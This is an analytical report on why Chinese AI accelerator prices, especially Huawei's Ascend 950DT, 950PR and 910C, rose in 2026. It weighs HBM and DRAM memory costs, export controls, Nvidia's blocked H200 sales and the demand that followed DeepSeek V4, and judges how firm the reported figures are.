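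If a gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5, it must sell for about three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Before the surge, HBM3E cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. If the ratio started at 4.5, a 20% rise in HBM prices and DDR5 rises of 45% in one quarter and 92% in the next would bring it down to 1.9, well below the break-even ratio of about three. TrendForce's estimate, which accounts for die sizes and losses, also shows DDR5 server modules overtaking HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026.

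Memory makers now had a reason to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM unless HBM buyers paid more. HBM had helped make DRAM scarce, and expensive DRAM then pushed up the price of HBM for 2027. TrendForce reported that talks over the 2027 contracts had stalled in June because suppliers wanted to earn as much from an HBM wafer as from an ordinary DRAM wafer.

The reported price of HBM4 roughly doubled in a year. Finviz's *AI Gold Rush Lets Samsung Demand Premium For HBM4 Chips* relays reports that SK Hynix set a price for Nvidia in the mid-$500s per stack in August 2025, and that Samsung was seeking about $700 by early 2026. Those prices work out to about $15 and $19 per gigabyte for a 36 GB stack, the size Micron makes for the same Nvidia system. Cantor heard at a trade show in August 2026 that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, 박 reported. TrendForce relayed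 similar figures from the brokerage Fubon Research, which put the price for Nvidia at $31–32, against $17–18 for HBM3E. The higher prices are probably for delivery in 2027, since Cantor was also told that the makers had sold all of their HBM for that year.

The makers do not publish their contracts, so these numbers come from analysts and unnamed industry contacts, and some of them conflict. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives TrendForce's average for all HBM in 2026 as $1.67 per gigabit, or about $13 per gigabyte. That average includes older generations, so it should be lower than the price of HBM3E, but the size of the gap suggests that the firms' estimates also differ. In August, forecasts of the 2027 rise in HBM prices ranged from just over 50% to UBS's 79%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK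 hynix* (2026). TrendForce later forecast that prices would more than double.

South Korean export figures are stronger evidence because they record actual shipments. The average export price of HBM rose sharply from March to July 2026 and fell 3.6% in August, according to 서울신문's *HBM 수출단가, 5개월 만에 내렸다* (2026). Some of the rise may have come from a shift to HBM4, which costs more than HBM3E and began shipping in volume during the same months, rather than from price increases on individual products. The August drop led some observers to think supply was loosening.

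The contract price of an outdated 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs rose from $1.65 in April 2025 to $27.50 in October 2026, 권 reports. Eight gigabits make one gigabyte, so the old chip had become more expensive per gigabyte than the HBM3E Nvidia was buying.

### Nvidia's servers and Chinese phones

Nvidia's customers still faced higher prices, even though Nvidia buys more HBM than anyone and had contracts for it. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune on 22 August 2026, said that companies building servers around Nvidia's chips had told large data-centre operators about the increases. Prices would rise by more than 15% in many cases on systems shipped from early 2027, depending on the chip generation and the amount of memory. The reporters' sources were unnamed and Nvidia did not respond, so the evidence is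 about as good as that for Huawei's increases.

The 15% does not measure what the extra memory costs. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so it could have absorbed some of the increase. TrendForce reported a Fubon calculation that Nvidia could keep its margin at 75–80% by charging more for its systems, even with HBM4 at nearly twice the price of HBM3E. To keep that margin, Nvidia would have to raise prices by several dollars for every extra dollar of cost.

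The figure also can't be compared directly with the 20–50% on Huawei's quotes, because one is for whole servers and the other for single cards. The timing of the increases is more informative. Nvidia's were to begin in early 2027, when new annual HBM contracts start. Huawei's came in the summer of 2026, which is consistent with not having such a contract, although strong demand could also explain the timing.

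Phones are a clearer example of rising costs. On 1 September Huawei, Xiaomi and Honor all raised prices in China on models already on sale. Huawei added 800 yuan to phones in its Mate 80 series and 1,000 yuan ($140–150) to the Pro models, according to Hou. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) lists increases of 300 yuan each for the Xiaomi 17 and 17 Pro, Xiaomi's second round in a month, and of 300 to 600 yuan for several Honor phones.

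Huawei publicly explained its phone price rises, which it did not do for its AI chips. Yu Chengdong, who runs its consumer business, had warned on 5 August that without large increases all phones "would be sold at a loss" because memory was so expensive. China's phone shipments fell 4.3% in the second quarter from a year earlier, which supports his explanation, since companies seldom raise prices in a shrinking market unless their costs force them to. Demand for Chinese AI chips was growing at the same time, so the same reasoning cannot show whether costs forced their prices up.

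### What Chinese chipmakers pay on top

The US limits on HBM do not cover phone memory, so Xiaomi and Honor were paying the world price. Chinese AI chip designers also face that price, and the limits put them at a further disadvantage in buying HBM.

The disadvantage grew during 2026 as memory makers committed more of their output to favoured customers. Around the turn of the year, Samsung and SK Hynix had reportedly turned down two- and three-year contracts because they expected to charge more each quarter. By August, Samsung was aiming to sell 60–70% of its memory under long-term contracts and had signed with five data-centre customers, according to *삼성, 메모리 '5년 계약' 시대 연다…CXMT 추격에 고객부터 선점* (조, 2026). Micron's largest agreements cap the prices of existing products at their second-quarter 2026 level. TrendForce expected further increases in server DRAM prices from the third quarter to fall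 mainly on customers without such contracts. Huawei and Cambricon cannot sign long-term contracts for HBM.

There was also less HBM to divert. When Samsung sold millions of stacks to China in late 2024, it had few Western buyers for them. By 2026 it was supplying HBM4 to Nvidia, and if Cantor's contacts were right, no maker had any uncommitted HBM for 2027. Anyone who diverts foreign HBM to a Chinese company has to outbid legal customers, pay middlemen and risk punishment.

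How much this adds is unknown because analysts have gathered only the prices paid by permitted buyers. Even among these buyers, AMD pays 25% more than Nvidia for the same generation of memory from the same company, according to Cantor, and a buyer with no legal access is in a far weaker position than AMD.

Making HBM domestically does not remove the premium either. At the illustrative success rates given earlier, 95% per bonding step for a newcomer and 99% for an established maker, the newcomer needs about 64% more memory dies for every good twelve-layer stack. CXMT's ordinary DRAM avoids these bonding losses, but it may not stay cheap. TrendForce expected CXMT's phone-memory prices to rise faster than Samsung's in the third quarter of 2026 if CXMT tried to close the price gap. If the 950PR does use LPDDR, its memory cost depends on the world price but not on the premium. The 950DT needs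 new HBM, so Huawei pays the premium on top of the world price.

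## Demand for Huawei's chips and the first price rises, January to August 2026

Huawei's AI chips were already rising in price in April 2026, five months before Reuters and Bloomberg reported the increases for the 950DT. The buyers who described that first rise blamed a rush of orders.

### From the first quotes to the April rise

Huawei sent samples of the Ascend 950PR to customers in January. By late March the tests had gone well, and ByteDance and Alibaba were planning orders, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). Its sources expected a card with ordinary DDR memory to cost about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) and a premium version with faster HBM to cost about 70,000 yuan. The DDR memory in the cheaper card fits Epoch AI's suspicion that the 950PR has no HBM.

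Huawei had struggled to sell the older 910C in large numbers to private internet companies, although the government was urging them to buy Chinese chips. The 950PR has only slightly more raw computing power than the 910C, but customers preferred it because it responded faster and worked better with CUDA, the Nvidia software that Chinese developers generally use. Huawei had previously relied on its own software, CANN, which made it harder to move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips.

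In April The Information reported that the price of the 950PR had risen 20% in recent weeks. It cited five people with direct knowledge of bulk orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. A 20% rise from the March quotes would put the DDR card at 60,000 yuan and the premium card at 84,000 yuan.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a September Reuters report, whose sources said the 950PR had sold for about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and had since risen to more than 80,000, an increase Reuters put at roughly 30%. At the start of the year the chip existed only as samples, and 60,000 yuan matches neither of the prices quoted in March. If the September price is for the DDR card, that card rose by at least 60% from its March quote, and most of the increase came after April. If it is for the premium card, the rise was closer to 15% and may have been over by the end of April.

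It is also unclear what the premium card was, because Huawei has announced only one type of memory for the 950PR. A second version of the 950PR seems more likely than the 950DT, which has faster memory. If the sources meant the 950DT, its quoted price more than tripled between March and September, a far bigger rise than anyone has reported.

### What DeepSeek V4 changed

DeepSeek released V4 in late April. Its earlier models had relied on Nvidia's H800 chips, and no one had yet shown that Huawei's Ascend chips could handle a leading model at scale, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). Huawei's engineers had reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch, and Huawei said that all its Ascend SuperNodes, large systems that link many of the chips together, could run V4 from the day of its release.

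Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends, and went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. V4 did not show that Ascends had caught up in training, but companies could offer the model to customers without training it. DeepSeek published V4 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it, so every cloud company in China could offer it, and each needed chips to run it.

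A single copy of the model needs several chips. The Manila Times' *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026) puts the larger version, V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion weights. In an 8-bit format each weight takes up one byte, so holding the model's 1.6 TB takes thirteen 950PRs with 128 GB each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a smaller total of up to 1 trillion weights, which would still fill eight chips. Users' conversations need more memory, and a popular service runs many copies of the model.

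Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses offered V4 on the day of its release. Within a week, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were approaching Huawei about new orders, and companies that rent out AI chips were also trying to buy, according to three people cited in The Manila Times. The same article describes the 950 series as the only Chinese chips that support a compressed number format, which Tom's Hardware identifies as the 8-bit format FP8, so other Chinese chips were a poorer substitute.

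DeepSeek said the supply of chips would stay tight until Huawei was shipping its 950 systems in large numbers, and that the price of using V4-Pro could then fall considerably in the second half of 2026. It was offering developers a 75% discount until 5 May, which must have added to the demand.

The 20% rise came before V4's release, so buyers were acting on what they expected the model to do for their business. ByteDance and Alibaba had already made their plans in March after testing the chip, so V4 was not the only reason for the orders. Costs may also have contributed to the price rise, since the winter's surge in DRAM prices could have made the 950PR more expensive to build. The Information's five sources knew about the purchases but may not have known what Huawei was paying for its parts.

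### What Nvidia could sell in China

Buyers would have had less reason to accept a higher price from Huawei if they could have bought from Nvidia. The brokerage Bernstein, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024. By spring 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at zero.

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022. For a time the H20 was the most powerful Nvidia chip it allowed, but Capacity reported in April 2026 that Beijing had blocked imports of it. Huawei's 950PR was also faster than the H20. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate of 2.8 times the H20's performance but warns that nobody can verify it, because it depends on a 4-bit number format that the H20 does not support.

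Nvidia's H200 would have been a more serious rival to Huawei's chips. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the US changed its licensing policy to permit them in January 2026. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

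China had also given its approval by late March, but no H200s had arrived by the end of April. Buyers could not meet both governments' conditions. Tom's Hardware reports that US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly in their operations abroad.

In July the United States licensed more buyers of Nvidia's H200, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Either the US condition reported in the spring had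 changed, or one of the two accounts is wrong.

Sales then grew for a few months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. But Beijing did not allow large-scale imports. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The $2.4 billion cannot have covered all the chips in Hong Kong, because they would then have sold for $4,000 each, a tenth of the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's newer B300.

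On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) points out that Washington had issued new export rules the day before, but Beijing's import limits could also explain the decision.

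When Huawei's prices first rose in April, Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's H200, and by August they could import only a few. Some turned to whatever Nvidia hardware they could find. In June, a dealer in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, said the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a professional graphics card, had risen from about 60,000 yuan in March to about 90,000, according to 上海证券报's *不只是苹果，华强北也“涨”声一片*. Ordinary graphics cards had barely changed in price. This is one dealer's account, and the professional card's large memory may explain part of the rise, but it suggests that AI buyers were bidding up more than Huawei's chips.

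### How many chips Huawei could make

Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to two of Reuters' sources in March. The sources expected mass production to begin in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. After V4's release, press reports predicted that this would be too few, and blamed US controls that keep SMIC from using the most advanced chipmaking machines.

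SMIC makes the 950PR's processor dies on a process it calls N+3. As with the 910C, wafer supply does not look like the main limit. The 750,000 cards need 1.5 million dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 140. If half are faulty, Huawei needs about 21,000 wafers a year, or 1,800 a month. That is 4% of the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its advanced production fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. The 950PR would need 9% of that lower figure.

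SMIC's slow production was a more immediate problem. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC started on the day DeepSeek released V4 would have become a finished chip around the end of December. Huawei therefore had to set most of its 2026 output before it knew how many chips customers would want, and some of it before customers had tested samples. When the orders came, Huawei could raise prices or make customers wait, but it could not make many more chips that year.

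Huawei could still choose which memory to put beside the dies. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million cards, up from 800,000 in 2025, based on the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Cards in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
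| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the memory stockpile left at the start of the year was enough for about 280,000 910Cs, so the other 150,000 would have to use memory smuggled in 2025. With the 80,000 950DTs, about 230,000 cards, or 15% of the total, depend on smuggled memory. DeepSeek's planned purchase of 160,000 950DTs would take half of that chip's estimated output.

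Epoch AI stresses that the exact mix is uncertain. Its figure for the 950PR is Huawei's reported target, which Huawei may not be able to reach. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure is also only what Huawei planned.

Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million cards into 880,000 H100-equivalents, which measure chips by their on-paper computing speed relative to Nvidia's H100. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would therefore provide about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei was expected to make that year. Beijing was keeping out enough chips to relieve much of the shortage because it wanted its companies to depend less on American technology.

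### What Huawei expected to earn

Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The forecast was based on orders that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others had already placed.

The revenue works out to about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimates of output. The average falls despite rising prices because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which cost much less than the 910C. According to Reuters, the 910C cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year.

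Even so, the $12 billion forecast looks low. If Huawei sold all the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's production estimate, at 50,000 and 90,000 yuan each respectively, it would take in about 76 billion yuan ($11.4 billion), excluding any sales of the 950DT. At the prices Reuters reported in September, the same sales would bring in about $16 billion. Actual revenue could be lower, because large customers may pay less than the reported prices, Huawei may deliver some of the chips it makes late in 2026 the following year, and Epoch AI's production estimate may be too high. But a forecast based on spring orders would miss any later price rises, and $12 billion leaves little room for them.

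### The price notices of June and July

In June several announcements of higher prices at Huawei appeared in the press. None of them named the Ascend chips.

The first reported rise concerned HiSilicon, the Huawei subsidiary that designs its chips. On 5 June Shenzhen Huaqiang, one of HiSilicon's main distributors, said that the prices of some HiSilicon products had risen, according to 证券时报's *深圳华强：近期海思部分产品价格上涨 公司将做好相关产品推广*. Four days later DIGITIMES's *HiSilicon chip price hikes* (2026) linked the news in its headline to China's supply of AI computing. The distributor had not said which products had risen or by how much. People in the industry guessed that these were security-camera chips, image processors and some AI chips for use outside data centres, according to 快科技's *海思成本攀升！华为7月1日上调智能会议终端、平板、企业智能显示器等产品售价* (2026). Such chips are much smaller than the Ascends that cloud companies buy.

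Huawei itself made the second announcement, saying in a notice on its website that it would raise the prices of its "intelligent collaboration products" from 1 July to relieve growing cost pressure, as quoted in Stuff's *Huawei's products are officially about to get more expensive* (2026). 快科技 describes these as video-conference terminals, business tablets and office displays. According to ProPakistani (2026), the notice said that the prices of key components had been rising quickly since the second half of 2025.

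Many reports made the increase sound broader than it was. Android Authority's *Price hikes are coming for another big Android brand* (2026) presented it as news about a phone maker, though it noted that Huawei had not listed the devices. *Huawei raises prices despite China smartphone gains, exposing AI cost squeeze* (Li, 2026) also treated it as a rise in smartphone prices. Huawei's consumer products were separately getting more expensive around the same time. In late June, an assistant at an authorised Huawei shop in Huaqiangbei told 上海证券报 that the price of a 16-inch laptop had risen from 5,399 to 5,999 yuan, and that tablets and phones would follow.

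The notices are good evidence that Huawei's component costs were rising, since the company said so publicly and its competitors were raising prices too. They don't show the timing or size of any price increase for Ascend chips, which use different memory and are sold to different customers.

On 17 June the Chinese brokerage Huatai Securities wrote that the country's AI chipmakers were entering a period of price rises, according to 每日经济新闻's *华泰证券：国产AI芯片正迎来涨价窗口* (2026). It expected the cost of buying HBM to rise by perhaps more than 50% in the second half of the year, and packaging and manufacturing costs to rise too. It also expected demand to far exceed supply until 2027, which would let the chipmakers pass these costs on to their customers. Brokerages have an interest in good news about shares, and this one listed price increases among the events that could lift the sector. But it made the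 forecast almost three months before the September reports.

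## The new prices and who reported them, September 2026

On 10 September 2026, Reuters reported that prices had risen at four Chinese chipmakers, as Huatai had forecast. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because the price talks were private. The table lists the figures they gave and how many of them supported each one.

| Card | Earlier price | New price | Increase | Sources |
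|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | not given | above 250,000 yuan | 20–50% in two months | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 | above 80,000 yuan | about 30% | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 | above 110,000 yuan | about 22% | 2 |
| Cambricon 690 | not given | not given | 20–30% in two months | 2 |

Reuters gave no percentage for the 910C, so the table's figure is calculated from the two prices. The sources also said that MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their prices similarly, but gave no prices for either company.

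### What the percentages imply

The 950DT's old quoted price has to be calculated from the new one, 250,000 yuan. It was about 167,000 yuan ($24,800) if the price rose 50%, or about 208,000 yuan ($31,000) if it rose 20%.

This assumes that every customer now faces the same price, but customers may have started from the same price and received different increases. If they all started at 208,000 yuan, the September quotes would range from 250,000 yuan to more than 310,000 yuan for those with the worst terms. Reuters' sources said only that the new price was above 250,000 yuan and that the increase depended on the contract, which is consistent with either possibility.

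The 950DT's price was also rising much faster than those of the older cards. It rose 20% to 50% in two months, or 10% to 22% a month. The 950PR's price rose by an average of less than 4% a month over eight months, although at least part of that increase came suddenly in April.

The Financial Times, cited in *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, reported that most of Huawei's AI chip orders in 2026 were for the 950PR, which did not have the biggest price increase. Buying every card Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would cost between 137 and 150 billion yuan at the old prices and 187 billion at the new ones, an overall increase of roughly 25% to 37%.

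The 910C's increase is the smallest of the three but perhaps the most surprising, because an old chip normally gets cheaper as its successor approaches. Even at 110,000 yuan, it's still the cheapest source of memory bandwidth in Huawei's range. One terabyte per second costs about 34,000 yuan on the 910C, 50,000 on the 950PR and 62,500 on the 950DT. The 910C was not a full substitute for the 950 series, because it lacks the 8-bit format that made those chips attractive for running DeepSeek V4. But buyers who could not get a 950DT had reason to buy a 910C.

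### Bloomberg's larger figure

Bloomberg's sources said the price of Huawei's most powerful accelerator rose about 60% over the summer, and that Huawei had told some customers about the increase. That accelerator must be the 950DT, since neither of the other two cards rose by close to 60% in Reuters' figures.

A 60% rise to 250,000 yuan implies an earlier price of about 156,000 yuan, which is below the range implied by Reuters' percentages. The two reports can still both be right, because Reuters' sources compared September's quotes with those of two months before, and "over the summer" may cover three. A customer's quote that rose 50% from early July and 60% from early June would have risen only about 7% in June.

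The two agencies' sources may also have known about different customers. A customer quoted 167,000 yuan before a 60% increase would now pay about 267,000 yuan, which is still "above 250,000". Bloomberg's figure would then come from a contract with worse terms than any that Reuters' sources had seen.

Under either explanation, some customers faced increases of 50% and 60%, but neither figure is an average. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported how many customers faced the largest increases. Their accounts differ more on the cause, with Bloomberg emphasizing demand and Reuters emphasizing the cost of memory.

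### How firm the figures are

Only Bloomberg's report adds to Reuters' evidence on the size of the increases. TrendForce and 观察者网 repeated Reuters' figures on the same day.

Reuters' own figures are not independent of each other either, because the same three people supplied all of them. If one of them had an unusual view of the market, several rows of the table could be wrong in the same direction. Reuters did not say whether the three worked for buyers, sellers or dealers. A buyer may know only the prices it was quoted, and a dealer's prices include the dealer's margin. A seller gains if customers believe waiting will cost them more.

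None of the four chipmakers responded to Reuters. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the report, since companies seldom discuss what they charge individual customers.

The quotes for the 950DT and the 690 are even less firm, because neither product had formally launched. Huawei gave its July quotes at least two months before the 950DT was due on sale. A price quoted that early is partly a guess about how much the card will cost to make and how many will work. Some of the increase may be Huawei correcting its early estimate before any customer had paid that price, although a company that had budgeted 167,000 yuan a card for a data centre would still have had to cover the difference.

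Some 950DTs may already have been in use. TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reports that Chen Lin, who runs Huawei's cloud business in China, said in June that the company would put the card into its own cloud in August. The first data centre known to run the cards did not open until mid-November, so the August deployment was either delayed or small.

The sale prices of the 950PR and 910C are better evidence, except for the 950PR's starting price, which is doubtful. Reuters' sources put it at 60,000 yuan, halfway between the 50,000 and 70,000 yuan that RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) reported in March for the card's two versions. The sources may have averaged the two prices. If they did the same for September, the 30% rise is also an average, and one version's price may have risen more than the other's.

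### Cambricon's reply

Cambricon told the Chinese newspaper 21世纪经济报道 (21st Century Business Herald) that it had published nothing about a price rise and could not judge future prices, and it warned investors not to trust market rumours, according to 观察者网. A member of its securities office, which deals with investors, gave a shorter version of the same answer by phone, according to 财闻's *寒武纪将上调人工智能处理器价格？公司回应* (2026).

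Cambricon's answer does not rule out the higher private quotes that Reuters' sources described. The company did not say that its quotes were unchanged, as it could have if that were true.

The company had been more specific in June, when apparent minutes of an internal briefing spread online. According to the minutes, Cambricon would finish delivering 120,000 to 160,000 units of its 580 chip to ByteDance in the second quarter and start delivering the 690 in the second half. A company representative told 第一财经 (*寒武纪再创新高 否认向互联网厂商大量供货*, 2026) that the document was an internet rumour and that Cambricon had not recently hosted any such briefing. The company had disowned only the document, although the article's headline describes a denial that it supplied internet companies in bulk. Neither Cambricon nor ByteDance had publicly confirmed doing business with the other.

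Cambricon's reply is weak evidence for or against a price rise, because the company would probably have given much the same answer whether or not Reuters was right. Its shares trade in Shanghai, and on the day of the June article they rose more than 16%, to a record that valued the company at up to 966 billion yuan. A casual remark about prices to one newspaper could move them again, so the company had reason to be careful.

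### What brokers say about the 690

Little of the information about the 690 comes from Cambricon. In June, 第一财经 (Yicai), a Chinese business news outlet, found no mention of the chip on the company's website or in its 2025 annual report. That does not mean the chip was far off, because the newest accelerator cards on the website used the 370, a chip from 2021, and the annual report's list of cards also left out the 590, which Reuters calls the current flagship.

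The most detailed description comes from Guohai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, in a research note of 11 August that 观察者网 summarises. According to the note:

- Cambricon has been mass-producing the 690 since early 2026.
- The package holds two logic dies and can perform more than 700 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.
- It has 196 GB of HBM3.

These are a broker's claims, and the 196 GB figure looks slightly wrong. The largest standard HBM3 stack holds 24 GB, so eight hold 192 GB, and no whole number of standard stacks holds 196 GB. If the note is otherwise right, the 690 has about a third more memory than the 950DT and twice as many stacks as Epoch AI thinks the 950DT has. Cambricon would therefore need a lot of HBM that it cannot legally import.

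Reuters said the chip had not formally launched, but it could still have been in mass production since early 2026, because a chipmaker can build up stock or supply large customers before a public launch. In that case, the 20–30% increase would be more meaningful, since customers would be negotiating over cards that already existed.

Neither Reuters nor the Guohai note, as 观察者网 summarises it, gives a yuan price for the 690. Cambricon's revenue provides only a rough upper limit on the price of its existing cards. 财闻 (Caiwen), a financial news site, puts that revenue at 6 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. If Cambricon delivered 120,000 chips to ByteDance in those six months, as the disowned minutes suggest, it could have charged an average of at most 50,000 yuan each. That is less than half the September price of a 910C, and the figure would be lower still if some of the revenue came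 from other customers.

### Who got the scarce cards

In early June, Tang Daosheng (汤道生), a senior executive vice-president at the large chip buyer Tencent, told 第一财经 and other media that his company was still short of computing power. He said he had dealt with many chipmakers and that none had enough capacity to meet the market's demand. In May, another Tencent executive had said that more Chinese chips would come into use in the second half of the year and hoped they would ease the shortage.

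Tencent responded by buying from several chipmakers at once. It is also the largest shareholder in one of them, Enflame (燧原科技), and was its biggest customer in 2025. The search company Baidu has its own chip business, Kunlunxin. Ties like these may help a buyer get cards during a shortage, but they don't increase the total supply.

ByteDance turned to Iluvatar CoreX, its third-largest domestic supplier. In June, according to 观察者网, Reuters reported that Iluvatar expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mainly for inference (running finished models for users), as more people used ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. By September, one of Reuters' sources said, Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance for the year to 100,000 and had handed over graphics processors it had set aside for its own use.

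Only one person gave the new figure, and ByteDance did not comment. The 100,000 is a total for the full year, which had almost four months left, so it probably includes chips Iluvatar had not yet delivered. It is about one fifteenth of the number of Ascend cards Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, though the two companies' products differ in performance.

ByteDance doubled its order with a smaller supplier that was raising its prices, which suggests that it could not get enough chips from Huawei and Cambricon. But the chips may do different jobs. 第一财经 relays reports that ByteDance trains its large models on high-end Huawei and Cambricon cards, and was considering Iluvatar's inference chips for services that answer many users at once. If so, a surge in Doubao's users could have led to the larger order even if Huawei had enough cards. The transfer of Iluvatar's own processors is better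 evidence of a shortage, because a company with enough stock would not have needed to give them up.

### DeepSeek's 160,000 cards

DeepSeek reportedly planned an even larger purchase of 160,000 950DTs for its data centre in Inner Mongolia. It will use them mainly for inference, according to the Bloomberg report, which TrendForce got through the Taiwanese site TechNews. Twelve of these 144 GB cards can hold the 1.6 trillion weights of V4-Pro in an 8-bit format, so 160,000 could hold at most about 13,000 copies.

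The order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT output for 2026, but Huawei does not have to deliver all the cards that year. The card was not due to go on sale until the fourth quarter, and DeepSeek had not finished the building, so many of the cards may arrive in 2027.

Estimates of what DeepSeek will pay vary widely. At the September quote, the order would cost $6 billion, or 12% of a Chinese AI chip market that Reuters puts at $50 billion. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), published four days before the Reuters report, values the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 (about 107,000 yuan) a chip. That is slightly less than Reuters' September price for the older 910C. It is also almost a third below the lowest earlier price for the ordered chip that Bloomberg's reported 60% rise implies.

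The lower value is weak evidence of a discount. AsiaAI.FYI, a newsletter that uses AI to summarise Asian technology news, took the story from TechNews and describes the total as an estimate. The total is exactly 160,000 times $16,000, so somebody may have multiplied the number of chips by an assumed round price. DeepSeek could still have negotiated favourable terms, since V4 had brought Huawei many other customers. If it did pay close to $16,000 per card, Huawei's quotes to other customers are a poor guide to what its largest buyers pay.

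## How far memory costs explain the increase

Reuters' sources blamed the new prices on memory. They said Chinese chipmakers had relied more on the grey market since the US limits of December 2024, and that HBM there typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. Memory makes up a large share of the cost of producing an accelerator, so the extra expense directly raises the card's price.

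Bloomberg linked the increase to demand "rapidly outstripping supply during the data center boom" in the opening of its report, which AInauten reproduces in *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This Summer*.

Memory costs and scarcity can both raise prices at once. If memory costs are the stronger cause, cheaper memory would bring prices down, but if scarcity is, prices would fall only when buyers had more cards to choose from. The reasons given for the increase may also be self-serving, since a seller would rather blame its suppliers than admit to charging as much as customers will pay. A buyer or dealer may just repeat what the seller said.

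### The increase per gigabyte

At the September quote of $37,255, a 20% increase added about $6,200 to the price of a 950DT, a 50% increase about $12,400, and Bloomberg's 60% about $14,000. RT en Español's *Huawei aumenta el precio de sus chips de IA más avanzados* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the Bloomberg report, gives the same new price of 250,000 yuan and says the rise took three months. This supports the idea that Bloomberg's figure is larger than Reuters' because it covers a longer period.

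If Huawei raised the price only to cover higher memory costs, dividing the increase by the card's memory capacity gives the rise in cost per gigabyte. The advertised version has 144 GB, but Epoch AI expects cards made in 2026 to have 96 GB. Reuters did not say which version its sources meant.

Companies often try to protect their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. At a gross margin of 55%, production costs are 45% of the price, so a seller must raise the price by $2.22 for every extra dollar of cost to keep the same margin. A given price increase can therefore be explained by a smaller rise in memory costs than if the seller passed on only the extra cost.

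| Increase in the quote | Added to the price | Extra cost per GB, no markup (144 GB / 96 GB) | Extra cost per GB, 55% margin kept (144 GB / 96 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6,200 | $43 / $65 | $19 / $29 |
| 50% | $12,400 | $86 / $129 | $39 / $58 |
| 60% | $14,000 | $97 / $146 | $44 / $65 |

The 55% is Cambricon's margin, used here because Huawei does not publish one for Ascend chips. If Huawei's margin were about 75%, like Nvidia's, memory prices would have to rise by only $11 to $22 per gigabyte on the 144 GB card to explain Reuters' figures.

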